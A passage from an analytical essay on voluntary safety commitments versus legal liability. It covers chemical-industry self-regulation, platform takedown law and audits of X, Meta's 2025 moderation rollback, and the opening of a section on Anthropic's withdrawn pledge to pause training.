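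Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members with similar non-members. This method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a little under 30% of the accidents members would otherwise have had. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but the 69.3% figure deserves little confidence.

### Whether liability explains the difference

If accidents fell while pollution did not, legal liability is one possible reason. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents reduces a company's potential liability and insurance costs, while several of the pollutants in the inventory were unregulated, so reducing them did not necessarily save the company money. This fits Shavell's point about harms that victims cannot easily trace, since the source of a slight rise in disease across a county is less obvious than the source of an explosion.

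But non-members faced the same liability for accidents, so liability alone cannot explain why members did better. At most, it explains why members took the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code.

The cost of accidents also goes well beyond lawsuits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million for the property damage in a chemical accident, and the company or its insurer bears much of that loss even if nobody sues. Injured employees in the United States usually claim workers' compensation and generally cannot sue their employer for negligence, so much of the legal cost of an accident reaches the company through insurance premiums.

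Improving safety may also have been cheaper than reducing pollution. The programme required chief executives to sign annual reports and answer to their peers, and plants to audit their own safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this kind of attention from managers can prevent accidents, especially since workers have their own reasons to avoid injury. To reduce pollution, a company usually has to redesign its production process or install treatment equipment.

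Another possible explanation, as King and Lenox acknowledge, is that members reported their emissions more fully than other companies did. Deaths are harder to leave out of official records. Researchers could isolate the effect of liability by comparing pollutants that cost about the same to remove but carry different legal risks. Without such a comparison, liability and cost are both plausible explanations.

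### Independent certification

The US association tightened the programme gradually. According to Nash, in 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and began sending a board committee the names of those that had fallen behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000, the association decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

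In 2002, the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. A 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, reports that certification began in 2005 and that members had until the end of 2007 to complete it. One reason for the overhaul was that the programme now required little beyond the law. Government rules covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Research may also have contributed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

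Later studies did not detect a benefit from certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Neither result rules out a small improvement.

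The most likely reason is that the auditors weren't checking emissions. Certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but it doesn't require any particular level of emissions, so the system can easily become cosmetic compliance.

Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported more truthfully when the researchers changed the system to reward accuracy. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution itself, so the comparison with Responsible Care is loose, but it suggests that auditors described as independent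 may still report inaccurately.

Evidence from Canada is more hopeful but weaker. The Canadian association introduced external verification in 1994, and its members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999. But members accounted for more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there are few non-members to compare them with. Moffet and colleagues also credit government reporting requirements and legal targets for the fall.

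### Inspections and threats

Membership may have weakened outside scrutiny. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that US workplace safety inspectors carried out fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections at members' plants than at others. Because planned inspections don't depend on an accident or complaint, they can reveal a broken promise before anyone gets hurt.

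*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) suggests that this is a bad trade. Short and Toffel examined a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that had committed to police themselves went on to improve their compliance with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

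The two findings are compatible because surveillance and threats affect a promise at different stages. Regular inspections make it more likely that somebody notices when a company breaks its promise, and inspecting competitors as well reduces the advantage they could gain by cutting corners. An explicit threat affects why a company makes the promise, and a company that only wants the threat to go away has little reason to do more once it has signed.

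Short and Toffel explain their results partly by moral motives, which enforcement can support or undermine, as the fine at the Haifa day-care centres may have undermined them. A simpler explanation is that the companies that volunteered without a threat were more committed from the start. Under either explanation, a regulator should be wary of relying on promises that it extracted by threatening punishment.

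This does not mean that regulators could drop penalties and keep only inspections. Companies presumably care about inspectors partly because inspectors can get them punished, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional deterrence. The legal scholar Salzman also says in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an article about the study, that there is plenty of evidence that "big sticks lead to better compliance".

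Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that self-policing was followed by fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution at facilities with clean records, but found no evidence of this at facilities with worse records. This is discouraging for Responsible Care, which attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that promised to police themselves, which could remove one of the conditions that made the promises work.

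The US nuclear power industry combined self-regulation with outside scrutiny. Its industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could turn to a government regulator with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the regulator its assessments of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also had an easier task than Responsible Care. It supervised fewer companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so a company that spent heavily on safety had less to fear from its rivals.

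## Copyright, intimate images and sex-trafficking law on online platforms

The studies of Responsible Care compared companies that differed in many ways besides membership. Online platforms allow a closer comparison, because US law has long treated the same post differently depending on who complains and why. A platform that ignores a report that a picture infringes copyright risks a lawsuit, but until May 2026 it usually risked very little by ignoring a report that the same picture was an intimate image posted without the consent of the person in it. The platform's owners, staff and stated values are the same in both cases, so if it responds differently, the law is the most likely reason.

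### Section 230 and copyright

Under Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, a website does not count as the publisher of what other people post on it. Someone libelled in a social media post can generally sue only the person who wrote it, whereas someone libelled in a newspaper's letters page can also sue the newspaper. The immunity has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, but courts have otherwise read it broadly. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, by Zeng, Smith and Danaher, describes how sex-trafficking victims and their families repeatedly sued Backpage, a classified advertising site, and lost because of Section 230. The law therefore keeps q, the chance of liability in Shavell's model, close to zero for most of what users post.

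Platforms still have reasons to remove harmful posts, since advertisers and users may leave and staff may object. Most large platforms therefore publish rules that go well beyond the law. These rules are voluntary safety commitments that a platform can rewrite when it likes, as Meta did in 2025.

Congress dealt with copyright separately in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which set up a notice-and-takedown system. The copyright owner sends the platform a notice identifying the original work and the post that copies it. If the platform removes the post promptly, it owes no damages for having hosted it. Otherwise it loses that protection, and the notice is evidence that it knew about the problem. A single notice can therefore raise q from almost zero to a serious risk.

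Some victims of intimate-image abuse have used copyright law for this reason, but it suits them badly. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so the law can help a woman who took the picture herself but not one whose partner took it. A victim who uses copyright law also has to give her full name and street address, which X, formerly Twitter, passes on to the person who posted the picture.

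### Fifty images on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, measured how much the legal difference matters in practice. They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with face-recognition and image-search tools that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

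The researchers posed as the women and reported every post through X's online forms. They reported copyright infringement for five of the accounts and a breach of X's own policy on non-consensual nudity for the other five. They then watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
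| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

In its policy, X promised to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of a sexual deepfake. On this evidence, the policy was symbolic compliance. X had last updated it in December 2021, ten months before Elon Musk bought the company and loosened its approach to moderation. The audit has no earlier baseline, so it cannot show whether X enforced the policy better under its previous owners. It does show that X still removed material quickly after copyright complaints under an owner with different priorities, 26 years after Congress passed the DMCA.

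X removed all the reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals probably reflect only about five separate decisions. Even so, if the type of report made no difference, five removals out of five for copyright reports and none out of five for the other reports would occur about once in 252 times.

A bigger concern is that only the nudity form asked for official identification, which a fictional person does not have. X may therefore have ignored the nudity reports because they were incomplete. However, when the researchers sent a copyright report with too little detail in an early test, X asked for more, whereas it never replied to the nudity reports.

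The posts were also unusual because they came from new accounts, showed only young white women, and averaged about eight views each. X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading widely. X had announced in January 2024 that it allowed consensual adult content, so its moderators have to judge whether the person in a picture agreed to its publication, which is harder than enforcing a ban on all nudity.

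Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, quotes Li, the study's lead author, as concluding that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports this for one platform during about four weeks in 2024. Researchers would need to repeat the audit on platforms with a stronger record of moderation before applying the claim about goodwill to the whole industry.

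### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, removed much of this asymmetry for intimate images. It made it a federal crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, even if that person doesn't own the copyright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal requirement and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

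Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This could matter a good deal, because Li and colleagues found in early tests that X did not remove an identical copy of a picture reported for copyright infringement, even from the same account. But the law firm Orrick's guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means.

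The FTC prepared for the deadline by writing to at least 15 large technology companies on May 11. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, because the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC threatened legal action in the letters but did not formally find that anyone had broken the law.

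Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act against people who publish the images. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from NCOSE, a campaign group that backed the law, reports the first seizures of website domains. In late September, the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Act seems to have become public by then.

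There is little data on compliance, partly because the Act does not require platforms to disclose how many images they remove or how quickly. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to publish these figures. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* compared several platforms' reporting forms and found that only some explicitly covered deepfakes.

Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting process at seven large services, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. They found the processes confusing and onerous, and most platforms kept reported images visible instead of hiding them as a precaution. Neither study measured whether platforms took images down within 48 hours. Repeating the audit of X would be a good way to find out, since the earlier results provide a baseline of zero.

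The copyright result suggests that removals should become much faster. But while a copyright owner can sue a platform directly, a victim whose request goes unanswered under the TAKE IT DOWN Act must rely on the FTC to take up the complaint, so q depends on the agency's staff, budget and priorities. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) expect that companies won't comply properly until somebody takes them to court.

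### Why platforms remove too much

A platform that leaves up a post it should have removed may pay a large penalty, but one that removes a lawful post usually loses only the small amount the post would have earned. Suppose a post is worth $1 to the platform and wrongly keeping it would cost $53,088. The platform does better by deleting the post unless the chance of a penalty is below about 1 in 53,000. Paying a moderator $2 to check whether the complaint is genuine would not make sense either, because the check costs more than the post is worth.

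The audit of X illustrates the problem, although Li and colleagues designed it to test something else. They sent the copyright notices under invented identities with randomly chosen US addresses. US copyright also generally requires a human author, so nobody may have owned the copyright in the AI-generated pictures. X nevertheless removed all 25 and suspended the five accounts that posted them. The removals show that copyright law is effective at getting a platform to act, even when the claim is false.

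The audit cannot show how common false claims are, because the researchers sent all the claims themselves. The DMCA discourages false claims to some extent, since the sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, and may have to pay damages for a claim they know to be false. X also emails the poster a copy of the notice, so the poster learns who complained and why.

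The TAKE IT DOWN Act offers less protection against false complaints. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims of intimate-image abuse, warned that the Act's removal duty has no safeguards against false or malicious complaints. The Act also protects platforms from claims over anything they remove in good faith, so a person whose lawful picture is removed may have no recourse. Li raised a similar concern with Hindi that other material might be removed along with the abusive images.

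Some over-removal may be acceptable, because a victim can suffer lasting harm within hours, while someone whose lawful picture is removed can often post it elsewhere. That argument is weaker when the complainant wants to silence somebody, for example by reporting a news photograph as an intimate image. A penalty for knowingly false requests, as in the DMCA, would address some of this abuse without slowing genuine requests.

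### Craigslist and FOSTA

In 2018, Congress created another exception to Section 230 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. Websites lost their immunity if they knowingly assisted, facilitated or supported sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

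Craigslist, one of the largest classified advertising sites, closed its entire US personals section on March 23, two days after Congress passed the bill and before the president signed it. It had tried narrower measures before. In 2009, it replaced its "erotic services" section with an adult section and said employees would review the ads. It closed the adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Many of the ads then moved to the personals section, where, according to Zeng and colleagues, they vastly outnumbered the genuine personal ads.

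The 2018 closure therefore removed mostly what Congress was targeting, but also every lawful advertisement from someone looking for a date. Other sites went further than the law required. The Erotic Review, where customers reviewed escorts, blocked all visitors from the United States, including those who only wanted to read it.

Craigslist's incentives help explain its decision to close its personal ads section. Users posted these ads for free, so closing the section probably cost the company little in direct revenue, whereas screening every ad would have been expensive and unreliable. Moderation could also have created evidence against the company. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that an indictment of Backpage's operators repeatedly discussed the role of the site's ad moderators.

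In Shavell's model, a company can lose no more in damages than its assets, A, but an executive can go to prison however little money the company has. Even a small chance of prosecution may make an executive abandon a service that earns little.

### How little prosecutors used the law

Prosecutors have rarely had to carry out that threat. GAO found that by March 2021, almost three years after FOSTA took effect, the Department of Justice had brought only one case under the law's aggravated provision. That case, filed in June 2020, was against the owner of a site called CityXGuide, and prosecutors had not sought restitution for victims. In an earlier case, they charged a defendant with the basic offence, but the judge acquitted him of it before the jury reached a verdict.

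Victims had not benefited from the right to sue either. GAO found one person who had sought damages under the new criminal provision, in November 2020, and the court dismissed the suit in March 2021.

Justice Department officials told GAO that FOSTA was still new and could not apply to conduct before April 2018, and that prosecutors already had success with racketeering and money-laundering charges. The second point is awkward for FOSTA's supporters because it suggests that prosecutors could pursue many of the worst sites without the law. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest of them, on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law.

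FOSTA changed Craigslist's behaviour almost immediately, even though prosecutors hardly used it. The penalty was severe and no court had interpreted the statute, so Craigslist had good reason to assume the worst, unlike the fined parents in Haifa, who knew exactly how much they would pay for being late.

### What the shutdowns achieved

Because Backpage disappeared within days of FOSTA's enactment, GAO concluded that nobody could attribute later changes in the market to either event alone. Together, the two events led many operators to move their sites overseas, mainly to Europe, while buyers and sellers spread across many smaller sites. Some of the business moved to "sugar dating" sites and forums where customers review people who sell sex.

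This made some investigations harder. Backpage had generally responded to legal requests for information, but foreign sites may ignore them, and requests through foreign governments can take months or years. A 2019 FBI document reported that the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since the seizure.

Zeng and colleagues compared US cities to see whether the closures of Backpage and Craigslist's personals affected crime. Both closed everywhere at the same time, but some cities had used them much more than others, so any effect should have been larger in those cities. The researchers found no effect on reported sex-trafficking cases or prostitution arrests. They also found no increase in rapes or murders of women, which some opponents had predicted because people selling sex would lose a way to screen their clients.

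The most likely reason is that the market moved to the remaining sites, which within a month had gained almost as many advertisements and visitors as the closed ones had lost. The study relies on reported trafficking cases, which may be a poor guide to how much trafficking occurs. Zeng and colleagues also stress that they measured the effect of the two closures, not of FOSTA as a whole, which might have deterred new sites from opening. But there is little sign that removing so much material reduced the harm that worried Congress.

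### Harms just outside the law

Legal liability quickly changed what these companies did, and in the case of copyright the change has lasted for decades. But the companies acted mainly on what exposed them to liability and gave much less attention to related harms. X removed the pictures named in a copyright notice and left identical copies online. Its own policy prohibited all of them, but the policy had no visible effect.

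The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar gap. It punishes people who publish intimate images and requires platforms to remove them, but unlike laws in the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia, it does not explicitly make creating them a crime. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, generated about 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days of X adding its image-editing feature to the main interface in late 2025. A duty to remove images on request does little to stop a company from offering a tool that makes them. Other laws might, because Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for content that somebody else provides, and Grok generated these images itself. Suits against chatbot makers raise a similar question about whether Section 230 covers what a company's own system generates.

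Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps in their stores. But a 2026 Tech Transparency Project investigation, which Harlan and colleagues cite, found that the nudify apps appearing in searches of the two stores had been downloaded 483 million times and earned more than $122 million. The stores' rules are voluntary and enforcing them would cost some revenue, so the result is similar to the one on X.

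Legislators could try to close such gaps by writing broader laws, but FOSTA shows that a company may withdraw a whole service if it is unsure what will trigger a severe penalty. If the duty is precise, the company can do exactly what it requires. Likewise, a narrow duty on AI developers to publish test results would not by itself make the tests thorough, but a vague law with severe penalties for any misuse might lead developers to withdraw features that most people use harmlessly. Users who want to cause harm might then switch to a model from a developer beyond the law's reach.

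## Meta's retreat from its own moderation rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, openly rewrote its rules, whereas X kept its policy against non-consensual nudity on its website but apparently did little to enforce it. In January 2025, Meta began to allow several kinds of hateful speech that it had previously banned, and cut back its automatic searches for many kinds that it still bans. No US law had required the rules or the searches, since most hate speech is legal in the United States and Section 230 protects platforms that host it. Meta had defended both the rules and the searches on ethical grounds, so the case helps show how well ethical conviction withstands pressure.

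### The rules Facebook built after 2016

After the 2016 US presidential election, critics blamed Facebook for spreading false stories and letting Russia use its network to influence voters. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the company responded by hiring 40,000 moderators, building software to find harmful posts, and spending $280 million on an Oversight Board to rule on difficult cases. It also became the world's largest funder of fact-checking organisations and showed viral posts to fewer people when those organisations found them to be false. The fact-checking programme started in 2016, reached Instagram in 2019 and involved more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025).

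In its policy, Facebook justified its rules against hate speech on the grounds that such speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and can promote violence offline. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* recounts that in 2019 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that rules against harassment protected free speech because frightened people stop speaking. The company also publicly committed to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights.

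But Facebook had other reasons. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* mentions pressure from regulators and threats of advertiser boycotts. Platformer reports that Zuckerberg expected the spending to earn goodwill, particularly among Democrats.

### What changed in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which volunteers write corrections. Meta publishes a note only if people with different political views agree that it is useful. It also began recommending political posts again after several years of limiting them.

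Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy includes a marked-up copy of the new text. Users may now call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, but still not because of their religion or race. Meta dropped specific bans on saying "I hate" about a protected group and on describing women as property, and deleted a sentence about intimidation and exclusion. It kept its bans on slurs, Holocaust denial and comparing people to insects. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the newly permitted posts, but Meta had only moved that ban to another part of the policy.

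The change in enforcement probably mattered more. Meta's filters previously scanned for any violation. Zuckerberg said they would now concentrate on illegal and high-severity content, and Meta would generally wait for a user to report anything less serious. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, identified three areas where Meta cut back its scanning: hateful conduct, bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement.

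Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. On Facebook, Meta acted on 5.8 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. When an Australian royal commission asked a Meta policy director to explain this 79% drop, he replied, "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Part of the drop presumably reflects the looser rules, which allow posts that Meta used to remove.

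### Did Meta keep searching where it faced legal risk?

If fear of liability determined which searches Meta kept, they should cover the content most likely to get Meta itself into legal trouble.

| Content | Automatic detection after January 2025 | Meta's own legal exposure in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | Kept | High: federal criminal law applies, and platforms must report material they know about |
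| Terrorism | Kept | Moderate: knowingly supporting a terrorist group is a crime, but suits over users' posts rarely succeed |
| Illegal drugs | Kept | Moderate: Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions |
| Bullying seen by teenagers | Kept | Substantial: 42 state attorneys general were suing over harm to children |
| Bullying seen by adults | Reduced | Low |
| Hateful conduct | Reduced | Low |
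| Threats and incitement | Reduced | Low: the person who makes a threat may be committing a crime, but the platform is rarely liable |

The pattern fits fairly well. Bullying is the closest comparison, because Meta relaxed its searches for adults but said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would continue to hide such posts from teenagers before anyone reported them. Meta also reduced its automatic enforcement against death threats, which are more serious than most scams and often illegal. The company's own exposure predicts that choice better than the severity of the harm does.

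But liability does not explain everything that Meta kept, because Meta does more than US law demands against both child sexual abuse material and terrorism. The law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to look for it. In 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit in which the plaintiffs argued that Twitter was liable for a terrorist attack because the group responsible had used its service.

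Meta also appears to have kept acting against child exploitation and sextortion (blackmail using intimate images), although its published totals do not measure how much it missed. Its reports of child exploitation rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the last, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In December 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion.

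Political pressure would produce much the same pattern as legal liability. Hardly anyone in Washington objected to Meta removing child abuse material or terrorist propaganda, but Republicans had complained for years about its rules on hate speech and misinformation.

### Why Meta changed course

Political pressure best explains the timing. In a book published before the 2024 election, Donald Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did "anything illegal this time". Meta was also defending an antitrust case brought by the federal government. It announced the new rules 13 days before Trump took office. It had reportedly told his officials beforehand, while the fact-checkers found out on the morning of the announcement. Trump said the change was "probably" a result of his threats.

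This pressure was partly legal, although it came from officials' power to prosecute and sue rather than from any law on hate speech. In the model used earlier, avoiding damages gives a company a reason to keep its promise. But legal exposure can also weaken a safety commitment. If keeping the promise makes a hostile prosecution more likely, the model's term for damages avoided becomes negative, and conviction has to outweigh a legal risk as well as the ordinary cost.

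In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) appealed to principle, saying that he still believed in the case for free expression he had made at Georgetown University five years earlier. Wrongful removals were also a real problem. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. EFF (2025), a digital civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging caused errors. Meta reported that it had halved its US mistakes by the end of March 2025.

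A sincere change of view could explain the edits that applied to every group, such as permitting "I hate", more easily than the special exceptions Meta made for gender and sexual orientation, two prominent subjects in Republican politics. Meta also made the changes hastily. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised the company for departing from its regular procedure and publishing nothing about any prior review of the effects on human rights.

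Cost is a weaker explanation for the announcement, since allowing a particular insult saves almost nothing and Meta had already built its filters. But Meta had been gradually spending less on fact-checking, and cost may explain more of what happened later. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people do, but in October 2026 its automated systems wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Employees also complained of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Cutting the people who correct mistakes is hard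 to reconcile with the idea that Meta's main concern was wrongful removal.

Rivalry with X seems to have influenced Meta mostly through Elon Musk's example. After buying Twitter, Musk cut its safety and moderation teams and relied more on Community Notes, which showed that a large platform could operate with much less moderation. Platformer argues that he also showed how easily a company could win Republican support. There is little sign that Meta's rules were driving users to X.

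Meta employees who believed in the old rules could not keep them in place. *Meta staffers reportedly furious after Mark Zuckerberg’s hate speech update* (Pringle, 2025) reports that employees were furious, and ten current and former employees told Platformer that the changes would probably increase harmful speech substantially. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so how much Meta would sacrifice for its rules depended largely on him.

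### Abuse of members of Congress

CCDH published the largest study of the effects in June 2026. It collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 House Republicans and 50 House Democrats with the most Facebook followers, covering the six months before and after the change. It used language models to identify comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, a WIRED article on the study, reports that threats and hate speech quadrupled.

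Those are raw counts, and the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The rates below adjust for this.

| | Comments before | Comments after | Increase in number | Rate before, per 100,000 comments | Rate after, per 100,000 comments | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2-fold | 82 | 136 | 1.7-fold |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3-fold | 314 | 536 | 1.7-fold |
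| Harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5-fold | 714 | 713 | None |

Growth in the number of comments accounts for all of the increase in harassment and a little under half of the increase in the other two categories. The raw counts still matter to a politician who receives four times as many threats, and they may partly reflect Meta's decision to promote political posts again. But the rates are a better guide to the effect of weaker enforcement, and a 1.7-fold rise is much smaller than the headlines suggested.

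CCDH judged both periods by Meta's current rules, so the increase consists of comments that Meta still claims to prohibit. Many of the examples disappeared from Facebook hours before publication, after WIRED sent Meta a list.

The models were about 79% accurate in manual checks. This presumably means about 79% of flagged comments were real violations, since a system that misjudged a fifth of all comments would have flagged far more than the 1.4% it flagged in the second period. Errors of this size would not create a 1.7-fold increase unless they became more common after the change.

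The change of government is a more serious problem for the study. Trump took office less than two weeks after Meta's announcement, and different people may have been the angriest commenters once the other party held power. CCDH had no comparison group, such as comments on the same politicians' posts on a platform that had kept its rules, so it could not separate the effect of Meta's decision from that of the change of government.

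A smaller study has a similar weakness. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, examined 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025. JNS reports that antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to 29.9 after February 4. But February 4 was four weeks after Meta's announcement, and it was also the day Trump proposed a US takeover of Gaza.

Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of all content views that involve a violation. Meta's claim and CCDH's could both be true, because comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Meta also measures prevalence against its own rules, so it no longer counts insults that it has decided to allow. The figure could therefore stay flat even if it would have risen under the old rules.

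### What Meta kept in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets regulators fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Platforms must make illegal content easy to report, and the largest must also assess and reduce wider risks to society. But the DSA does not require them to ban hateful speech that is legal.

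According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin*, Meta's looser hate-speech rules applied worldwide immediately, so the Digital Services Act did not keep the old rules in place in the EU. Schneider notes that several of the newly permitted kinds of speech are illegal in most European countries. Meta's policy includes instructions for EU users on how to request removal of such speech under national law.

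Even that procedure improved only under legal pressure. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that users had needed up to 20 clicks to report illegal content. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by promising to reduce this to two.

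It is less clear how far Meta reduced automatic detection in Europe. CCDH said in early 2025 that the other major changes affected only US users at first, but by April the Oversight Board was describing a global rollout. Since about 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, US changes alone probably cannot explain the 79% fall in Facebook's action against hate speech.

Meta's fact-checking programme survived in the EU, where the news agency AFP was still working for it in June 2026, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). But AFP was also working for it in Asia and Latin America, where the DSA does not apply, so European law cannot be the only reason Meta kept the programme.

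In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries and suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, so the change could be substantial. If Meta drops fact-checkers in Latin America but keeps them in Europe, the EU's Digital Services Act will look like a more important reason for keeping them.

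Meta has not promised to keep its moderation rules in Europe either. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta said it was still evaluating whether to continue its existing practices. The DSA may even have led Meta to publish its voluntary enforcement figures less often. Meta used to release them every quarter, but its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to twice a year from 2026, to match the DSA's reporting schedule.

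## Anthropic's pledge to pause training

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful AI if its safeguards fell behind. No law required the promise, just as no US law had required Meta's moderation rules. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. Its leaders argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the world might be less safe. They did not say they had become less worried about AI.

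### How the policy worked

Anthropic made the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy was the first safety framework, a public document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply in response. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

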